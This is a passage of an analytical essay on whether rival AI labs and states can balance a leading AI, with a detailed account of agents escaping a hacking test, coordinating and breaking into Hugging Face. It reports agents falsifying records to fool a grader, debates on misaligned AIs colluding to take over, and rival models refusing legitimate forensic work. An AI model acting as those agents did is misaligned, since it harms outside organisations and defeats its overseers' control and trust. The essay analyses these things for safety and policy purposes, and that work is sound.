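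Buterin admits that getting everyone to use an adviser would be slow, but he thinks it might be enough to protect the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs. This seems the most practical version of his proposal, as long as the advice doesn't all come from the lab whose model is doing the persuading.

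### Biology

Laboratory workers spend much of their time waiting. Cells need days to grow, supplies have to arrive, and a mistake made on Monday may not show up until a test on Friday. The work also requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

The best evidence on how much AI helps with this work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous biology.

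Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Those with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, and they got further through most of the procedures. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

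The trial's result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have lowered people's chances by about a quarter, more than doubled them, or had an effect anywhere in between.

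The trial compared having AI with having none, a much bigger difference than one model generation. If all the progress up to mid-2025 improved results by a factor of about 1.4, and probably less than 2.6, it would be surprising if the next model a few months later were decisive for a beginner. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and some of their failures were intellectual, such as recommending the wrong materials, so newer models may have fixed them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and may gain more from better ideas. Real attackers would also have to equip a laboratory, which the researchers supplied in the trial.

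Physical work also slows the defence. Suppose a country can fit air filters in 2 per cent of its buildings each month, so the job takes 50 months. A better model that made installation 10 per cent faster would save about four and a half months, but starting six months earlier with the existing model would finish the job six months sooner. Buterin agrees that many of his proposed defences are unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, as opposed to the world of *AI 2027*.

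The physical delay that Davidson counted on helps less against a disease, because a disease spreads by itself once someone has made it. Defenders need equipment in millions of buildings before an attacker succeeds once in a single laboratory.

### War

Military historians have long argued about how much a technical lead is worth. *Military Power* (2004), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, sorts the existing explanations of victory into three groups: larger numbers, better technology, and "force employment", meaning how armies use what they have (The Dupuy Institute, *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?*, 2016). Biddle argued that force employment is often decisive because armies that spread out, hide and coordinate their weapons well can survive modern firepower, while other armies are fully exposed to it.

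Biddle's cases seem at first to favour explanations based on numbers or technology, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*. In the spring of 1918, Germany broke through the Allied lines after years of near-stalemate. In Normandy in 1944, the British failed to break out in Operation Goodwood, despite a large advantage in tanks and aircraft. Biddle explains both results by how the two sides fought. He also tested his theory with statistics and computer simulations, and it did better than its rivals in every test. A scholarly review, *Military Power* (2005), describes his claim more modestly, saying that how armies fight matters about as much as their size and the quality of their technology.

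The 1991 Gulf War is the best counterexample. Biddle concedes, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), that the American-led coalition's technology would probably have beaten Iraq however the two sides had used their forces. Coalition tank crews could see Iraqi tanks through darkness and smoke, often before the Iraqis could see them. But in a 1996 essay, recalled by a reviewer in the Washington Examiner, Biddle had argued that technology alone didn't explain why the victory was so one-sided. Iraqi mistakes left their forces exposed, and the coalition's weapons then inflicted heavy losses on them.

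This suggests that a technical lead helps most against a badly prepared opponent, as it did in the hacking tests. The coalition's lead was much larger than a few months, since it consisted of thousands of tanks and aircraft that its members had spent years building and learning to use. A lab with a better model has none of these, and an army would need time to put the model into its weapons and plans.

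However, if Biddle is right that skill matters more than equipment, an AI that supplies skill could be worth more than a better tank. Human soldiers take years to learn new tactics, but a fleet of autonomous drones could receive them overnight in a software update. An army with many such drones could turn a better model into an advantage much faster than any army in Biddle's cases could have.

### What limits each contest

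| Contest | Main limit | What a lead of a few months probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | Skill at finding and using flaws | A lot, until defenders repair the flaws |
| Mass persuasion | Number of conversations and access to listeners | A few points per conversation, most of which fade |
| Biological attack by novices | Manual skill and laboratory time | Little |
| Biological attack by experts | Unclear, probably a mixture | Unknown, possibly a lot |
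| Protecting buildings from disease | Manufacturing and installation | Little |
| War with human-operated forces | Weapons, numbers and training | Little within months |
| War with large autonomous forces | Weapons, numbers and software | Possibly a lot |

The rows about experts and autonomous forces are the most uncertain, and they cover the areas outside software where the balance of power could fail soonest. $W$ could also shrink if robots did most laboratory and factory work, and more of each contest would then depend on who had the better model. A leader with a lasting advantage in intelligence would therefore have a strong reason to build those robots first, but building them would take time and materials, and rivals and governments would have a chance to notice.

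## What happened when unreleased models broke into outside systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that did most of it ran on a model nobody outside OpenAI could use, and Hugging Face had no equally capable model to defend itself with. It noticed the intrusion, but by the time it shut the agents out, they had gained administrator-level control of part of its systems. Hugging Face reconstructed most of what they had done with the help of an open-weight model. OpenAI didn't find out that the agents were its own until a week after they were shut out.

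### The attackers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using them for hacking. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face's records begin on 9 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over the four and a half days from then.

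The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, so its advantage probably came from that training rather than its size.

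Agents based on the unreleased model got further, obtaining administrator-level access. One Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, but the system denied its attempts to get wider access. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because the agents shared their discoveries and OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind took part.

In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported the scale of the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent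 quickly took part.

METR found that the agents' written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. This contradicts Forlini's (2026) earlier suggestion, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the models may not even have considered their behaviour cheating.

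Agents running on a model about to go on sale cooperated with agents running on a hidden one, although nobody had asked them to. This gives some support to Demski's worry that the second-strongest AI might join the strongest instead of resisting it. But both models came from the same lab and were trying to pass the same test, so the case is weak evidence of how models from rival labs would behave.

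### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with first detecting the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise in its security records, and a combination of signals exposed it. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and one of the improvements the company announced fits with that account: serious warnings would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

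By OpenAI's account, the models took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the failures made the attack harder to follow. Hugging Face said its staff had to piece together thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the security training organisation SANS, adds that each early probe was too minor to trigger an alarm.

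If Hugging Face shut the agents out once in 17,600 actions, the chance of a lockout per action was less than one in ten thousand. By the lockout formula from the discussion of cyber attacks, an attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would eventually get past such a defence about 95 per cent of the time. The estimate is crude, since most of the actions were small steps and not separate attempts to break in, but it suggests that a much weaker model with the same persistence might have succeeded too.

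Once Hugging Face realized it had an intruder, it closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and called in outside forensic specialists and the police. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because stray code from the test looked just like real malware. The only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test.

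Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which is consistent with the transcripts METR read. The attack had already weakened by then, because a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator METR had identified, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Nobody knows how well Hugging Face would have done if the coordinators had still been running.

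### When other labs' models refused to help

Hugging Face first used the leading commercial models to try to work out what the agents had done. This meant giving them real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

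The company switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. GLM-5.2 also decoded most of the instructions that the agents had scrambled. Because the model ran in-house, no stolen credentials left the company.

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was a much weaker attacker than the best closed models, but it was good enough to investigate this attack because reading an attack's traces takes less skill than inventing one. This supports the balance-of-power argument about defence, at least for investigation. It is much weaker evidence that such a model can stop an attack, since the agents already had administrator-level access.

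The refusals also mean that Hugging Face was at a greater disadvantage than the gap between internal and public models suggests. A better public model doesn't help a defender if its safeguards block the work, so the relevant gap was between OpenAI's unreleased model and the best model that would do the analysis. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it, but did not conclude that labs should remove their safeguards. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders only after the attack was over.

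Lee gives the same advice and recommends decoys, such as fake accounts and fake servers, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. A decoy doesn't need a strong model to work. Nobody with a legitimate purpose should touch one, so a single touch is a clear warning. Hugging Face had thousands of ambiguous warnings but no clear one like this.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the test answers, and OpenAI at first gave the same explanation. METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. The agents wrongly believed that the automated grader would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

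An attacker with this goal is a poor example of how one that wants power would behave. The agents had no use for Hugging Face once they knew how to pass. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agents ran destructive commands on the company's cloud services only as simulations. An attacker that wanted to wreck the platform would have run them for real, and one that wanted to keep its access would have had good reason to work more slowly and leave fewer traces.

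Agents falsified records of what they had done in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined. The reasoning METR saw was always about fooling the grader, never people, and the falsifications it found were small tests. But METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

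The unreleased model may also have mattered less than the breach suggests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were familiar. Tech Trenches reports that Hugging Face thought a capable human could have found the same flaws. Lee's post-mortem calls the breach the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack, but Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig had claimed to find autonomous ransomware earlier that month. It's quite possible that Sol alone, with its safeguards off and several hundred copies running, would also have broken in.

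### How long victims waited

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of its internal services. It took the service offline, made some fixes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

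When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't suspect its own models. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents' behaviour, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

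On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true, but the statement omits that the discovery came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. OpenAI found the breach later than Hugging Face did, despite having better models and full access to the agents' records. It believes the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have caught the agents, but it hadn't applied that monitoring to the test.

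This counts against the assumption that rivals know roughly what the strongest party has and notice when it acts. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which one. It guessed that someone was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, and it had no reason to suspect a model that its maker had never announced. If the attack had continued, Hugging Face wouldn't have known whom to ask to stop it.

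Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other online services, and on 28 July OpenAI was still notifying the owners. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

Other labs, including Meta and Google, have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth case in September. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which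 major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That count includes misbehaviour much milder than break-ins, so it is a poor measure of how often outsiders are harmed.

OpenAI took much longer to warn the Australian government about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026, OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

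| Breach | Agents had access | Lab knew | Lab's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | To Hugging Face on 20 July, to the public on 21 July |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | – | To the public on 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | To the government on 10 September |

A dash marks an unknown date. The Australian government waited at least ten weeks after the access, and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. Hugging Face found the agents within days because it was monitoring its own systems. If it had waited for OpenAI to warn it, they could have stayed inside for another week.

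## Do rival labs' internal models balance one another?

Hugging Face had no model to match the one that attacked it, but other labs probably did. The balance-of-power argument requires only that someone independent of the leading lab have an AI nearly as strong, and the other labs are the obvious candidates. If rival labs can balance one another in this way, the gap between internal and public models matters much less than the gap between one lab's best internal model and the next lab's. For the leading American labs in 2026, that second gap was probably a few months or less. It is much less clear that the labs would use their models to stop one another.

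### How close are the labs?

The usual evidence that rival labs are close in capability is how quickly the public lead changes. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes as the lead changing hands 17 times. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

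That makes the race sound more even than it was, because a lab can break its own record. A later edition of the index, in which Epoch AI names the lab behind each record, also lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. OpenAI built 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two, and the leading lab changed only nine times. By the release dates in that edition, OpenAI held first place about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026.

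The time rivals take to catch up is a better measure of the gap between labs. OpenAI set ten records between September 2024 and April 2026, and by Epoch's scores, another lab took a median of about 15 weeks to release a model that scored at least as high. Counting scores within one point as equal, which seems fair when the margins of error are several points wide, shortens the median to about 10 weeks. With task length doubling every four months, a lag of 10 to 15 weeks means that the leader's model can handle tasks 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the runner-up's. That advantage would not be large enough to let the leader ignore everyone else.

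These waits are shorter than the time it usually takes to develop a flagship model, so the rivals must often have had a comparable model well under way when OpenAI released its own. In the spring of 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro led the public index from 23 April to 9 June, but Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since February. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but about two weeks after the announcement OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step simulated network. Each finished three runs in ten.

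Both companies also seem to have had strong unreleased models that autumn. The Axios report by Mills cites recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic that shocked researchers, and each company has published mathematics from an unreleased model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that these systems are different from GPT-6.2. There is less evidence about Google. Epoch's data include an unreleased DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician, dated May 2026, but no score for it.

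### Why public rankings can mislead

Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the scores of two labs' best public models, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ the number of points by which each lab's best internal model exceeds its public one. The difference between their internal frontiers is

$$(P_A - P_B) + (G_A - G_B).$$

A public ranking covers only released models. In Epoch's later edition, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in June 2026. Scores usually rise 14 points a year, so a lab that holds its models back one month longer than its rival gains 1.2 points in its unreleased models, enough to reverse the order. The public order was also doubtful, since Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in the earlier edition.

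A lab's public models can be a poor guide to its internal ones, as Google's were in 2026. At the end of July, its highest-scoring public model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, which was almost 8 points below Fable 5, or nearly seven months behind at the usual rate of progress. On 10 November it released Gemini 4 Carbon, which competed with the newest Claude for first place. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on one test in Anthropic's own comparison table. If Google's internal models had been no better than its public ones in July, it would have had to make about ten months of progress in a little over three months. It seems more likely that Google had much better models in July than it was selling.

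The rankings also depend on which versions of a model a lab sells, and at what price. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each question, scored 3 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5 released the same day. A lab that sells its most expensive setting can therefore look two or three months ahead of a lab that keeps a comparable setting for its own researchers.

No direct comparison of internal models exists. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no such figures from other labs. Scores from different labs would also be hard to compare. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Mowshowitz adds that labs split text into fragments differently,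 which changes the score. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief makes the same objection to comparing scores. Pachocki thinks labs could find a common method if they agreed to be open with one another.

### What could a rival lab do?

If staff at Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's newest model was out of control, or that OpenAI's executives were planning a coup, they could tell the government and the press and offer defensive tools to the likely victims. They could not lawfully break into OpenAI's computers, because American law generally forbids unauthorised access even in response to an attack. A private company also has no police powers and no general duty to protect the public from a competitor. Anyone at Anthropic who wanted to intervene would be asking the company to take large legal and commercial risks for people who aren't its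 customers.

The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing so far to a real test. Other labs' models refused to help with much of the investigation, although nobody at those labs had decided to withhold help.

Rival labs are much better at limiting one another's commercial power. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days later at the same prices. A lab that tried to exploit its customers would soon lose them. This helps prevent one company from taking control of the economy by ordinary means, but customers can't punish a secret attack until they know about it.

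The most plausible way for one lab to check another is through a government, which has legal authority companies lack. A second lab's models could help officials inspect the first lab's systems or defend against them. Lukas Finnveden, who with Davidson co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, thought it plausible that the US government would want several companies to supply AI to its armed forces. Different military units could then run on different systems, so no single lab's AI would control them all. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible but did not expect it in his scenario, because using several suppliers would slow the United States in its race with China and officials would already trust the leading lab's AI.

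This protection depends heavily on one government. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was developed in the United States, so the labs that might balance one another are subject to the same laws and the same president. In the summer of 2026 the US government held up releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could use the same power to make labs help it against another lab, or to merge them. If the plotters were senior officials, they could pressure all the labs at once, so having three good labs instead of one would help much less. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might cause a merger even if nobody had planned one.

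Large American AI companies also work together on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) mentions that the forum joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in condemning Chinese labs that copy American models by training on their answers. It also recommends that the government make it easier for American labs to share technical information and intelligence about threats. This could help a lab notice a danger that another has already seen. But the forum depends on its members' goodwill, so it is poorly placed to confront one of them, and the copying it condemned was done by outsiders.

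Cooperation could also keep the labs close in capability. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI better. A leader that stopped at such a limit would give the others time to reach it. PYMNTS reports that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

### One flaw in every lab

Having several labs also helps less if their AIs go wrong in the same way. Demski worried that labs' similar training would cause this, and added that contaminated data had already made one AI act like another. The Axios report gives this some support. Mills's sources describe the same problems in the most advanced internal models: earning rewards without doing what was intended, and hiding their reasoning or writing a false account of it. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

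Labs' models differ in some respects. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But labs deliberately train models to refuse, so differences in refusals don't establish that the models would have different goals.

A simple calculation shows why shared flaws matter so much. Suppose that each lab's AI has a 50 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. If the chances are independent, three labs all fail 12.5 per cent of the time and five labs about 3 per cent. Now suppose there is a probability $c$ that a shared flaw ruins every lab's AI, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability $q$. The chance that all $n$ labs fail is

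$$c + (1-c)\,q^n.$$

If $c$ is 30 per cent, $q$ has to be about 29 per cent for each lab's overall risk to stay at 50 per cent. With three labs, all of them then fail about 32 per cent of the time, and with five, about 30 per cent. Adding more labs can't bring the figure below 30 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. More competitors protect against mistakes that labs make separately, but hardly at all against mistakes they make together.

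If the flaws are mostly separate, Davidson's point that one lab with a trustworthy AI might be enough becomes important. He thought that its AI could build defences against all the others. Kokotajlo thought it might be tolerable for weaker AIs to be untrustworthy, but "very much not OK" if the most powerful ones were. The two views conflict when the only trustworthy AI belongs to the lab in third place. Davidson would expect it to have time to help, because he thought takeover would be slow, while Kokotajlo would expect the leader to have outmanoeuvred it. Evidence from public models suggests that the third-place lab can be many months behind, as Google appeared to be in July 2026, but it can't show how far behind Google really was.

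### Would untrustworthy AIs join forces?

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. If every leading AI were misaligned, having several of them would protect people only if the AIs did not join forces. Finnveden wrote, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, that several misaligned superintelligences, with no trustworthy one among them, would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

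A commenter called GideonF thought this was far from certain. With three such AIs, one of them might offer to defeat the other two with humanity's help in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources. That is better than a third. An AI that cared only about its expected share would prefer the humans if

$$0.8\,p_H > \tfrac{1}{3}\,p_A,$$

where $p_H$ is the chance that the alliance with humans wins and the humans pay, and $p_A$ is the chance that the AIs' coalition wins and its members keep to the split. On these numbers the AI should side with humans as long as $p_H$ is more than about 42 per cent of $p_A$.

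Davidson thought an AI would have more reason to trust promises from humans than from other AIs, because humans have legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs that plan to seize power by lying and breaking the law have little reason to trust one another, and he compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win. He also thought humans might need to offer much less than 80 per cent. An AI that gains less and less from each extra share of resources might settle for a small share, which a few people could offer without the agreement of all humanity. A single defector could also expose all the other plotters.

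Thane Ruthenis, another participant, doubted that any such deal could be real. Humans could neither verify that a superintelligence would keep its word nor force it to, so it would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, it would build the tools to fail. Even if it gave a mathematical guarantee, it could exploit bugs in the software that checks the proof, or mistakes in how people understand the guarantee.

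This seems right about an alliance in which humans must rely on a far superior AI after the victory, but much less convincing about one AI informing on another. If an AI hands over records showing that another tried to copy itself out of the lab, people can check the records without trusting the AI that supplied them. Finnveden had argued that once AIs passed some level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge competing claims about which AIs were dangerous. Davidson answered that people could understand evidence of such an escape attempt, though he found it plausible that an AI would choose only plots too complicated for another AI to expose.

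Finnveden favours offering AIs deals but doubts that humans would make good enough ones. Even if a credible offer of a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover, he put the chance that anyone would make it below 50 per cent. He also thought AIs could arrange to keep some power over one another after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to depend on promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would become good at making useful deals, while humans might not.

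The only evidence from real systems is the Hugging Face attack, which slightly favours Finnveden, but humans had not made the agents involved an offer. Davidson's argument is stronger for AIs slightly more capable than humans, whose plots people could still follow with help, than for the vastly superior ones Ruthenis had in mind.

### The United States and China

Unlike rival American labs, China's government has the authority and armed forces to resist an American company or government that tried to dominate the world. But Chinese labs are further behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a score that OpenAI had first passed in March, a lag of about four and a half months, though the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score makes anything from three to seven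 months plausible. Kimi K3 also outscored the best models that Google, Meta and xAI had publicly released by then.

The lag between the two countries' internal models could be quite different from the lag between their released ones. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open-weight releases and keeping their best models to themselves, so outsiders may soon learn less about those models.

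Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, argues that the two countries should not be close. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese labs from copying its models. It gives several reasons:

- A government can put a model's new abilities into military use within weeks.
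- If a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.
- A close race would push labs on both sides to release models before they had tested them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate.
- Talks with China about safety would go better if the United States had a large lead.

The argument about racing is serious, even though Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. The evidence that Chinese labs take less care is also fairly good, though a little old. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

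A lead of that size would end any balance between the two countries. If task length doubles every four months, a system 12 months ahead can handle tasks 8 times as long, and one 24 months ahead, 64 times as long. Buterin conceded that defence is unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead. Anthropic accepts the imbalance because it expects democratic institutions to restrain whoever holds the lead. Yet its paper also argues that AI could free authoritarian rulers from needing human enforcers, and Davidson and his co-authors make the same argument about plotters in established democracies. A two-year lead would protect Americans from the Chinese government, but it would also remove a foreign check on the US government.

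Buterin had objected to this kind of reasoning ten months earlier, worried by the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, align it and win the race. Kokotajlo agreed, even though he expects attackers to have the advantage over defenders. He would prefer international control of AI development, with a body more like the UN Security Council than a single dominant power. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the United States and China each have a veto on the Security Council, which makes a binding treaty unlikely. Buterin's objection only partly answers Anthropic, which wants a group of democracies with several labs to lead and doesn't propose a single dominant AI. But to Beijing, a 24-month American lead would look much the same whether one lab held it or three.

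A balance between the two countries would not necessarily protect anyone else. Kokotajlo imagines the leading American and Chinese labs, or their AIs, ending up with nearly all the power between them. If they then make a deal, he writes, "the whole rest of the world gets cut out".

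## Does secrecy about capability make rivalry more dangerous?

Two closely matched governments or labs can still end up in a fight if one underestimates the other, so a balance of power also depends on rivals knowing each other's strength. But revealing a capability can weaken the side that reveals it, and rivals who see each other's capabilities clearly sometimes take more risks than rivals who don't. Secrecy about AI is probably most dangerous between governments, because they can attack one another. Between labs, the benefit of openness depends largely on whether they can use it to agree on limits.

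### Why hidden strength can cause a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard explanation of how secrecy about strength can lead to war. War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

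Suppose countries A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from a war, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose A may have an unreleased model that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. With the model, A expects 70 from a war and will refuse any less. B has to make an offer without knowing whether the model exists:

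- If B offers 70, A accepts in either case and B keeps 30.
- If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when A has no such model. When A does have it, there is a war, from which B expects only 10.

If $h$ is the probability that A has the model, the low offer is better for B when

$$60(1-h) + 10h > 30,$$

which means whenever $h$ is below 60 per cent. So B can sensibly risk a war even if it thinks the hidden model is slightly more likely than not to exist. If B knew for certain, it would offer 70 and nobody would fight.

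A can't solve the problem by announcing the model, because it would say the same thing without one to get the better offer. One of Fearon's historical examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japan's military chiefs privately put their own chances at about even. Japan opened the war with a surprise attack on Port Arthur, and it could hardly have described that plan in advance to prove its strength.

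Fearon's other main explanation is that a state may be unable to credibly promise not to use its future strength. If B can see that A will be unstoppable in a year, B may attack now even though its information is accurate. Openness can prevent wars that start from a misjudgement, but it can also alert a state that it is about to lose its last chance to act.

### What a side loses by revealing a capability

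In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine when a state should reveal a secret military capability to a rival. Revealing it may deter the rival or win concessions, but it also lets the rival look for a counter. They argue that the choice depends on how easily the rival could find one and whether the state has something else to use if it does. A state with several ways of achieving the same result can reveal one of them with less risk.

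Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) describes a similar problem in arms control. It argues that monitoring has to show that a state is complying without making the state easier to attack, and that often no arrangement does both. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of the paper's cases, inspections that could have reassured Iraq's enemies could also have helped them attack it.

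Labs face a commercial version of this trade-off, which is why Anthropic cut so much evidence from METR's report. The public got the conclusions and had to trust METR's judgement.

Labs that are behind learn a lot from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They train on American models' answers, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. Most of this is possible only if the leading lab has released a model or described a method. A test score helps them much less, since it shows that a level of ability is possible but not how to reach it.

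Hacking ability differs from most military secrets because nearly everyone benefits from the defense against it. If a lab reveals that its model can break into common software, developers repair the software. The repair deprives an attacker of its weapon but does little harm to a lab that never planned an attack. Outsiders should therefore expect to hear more about dangerous abilities from owners who don't intend to use them, and a lack of announcements is poor evidence that nobody has more dangerous abilities.

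### The race model

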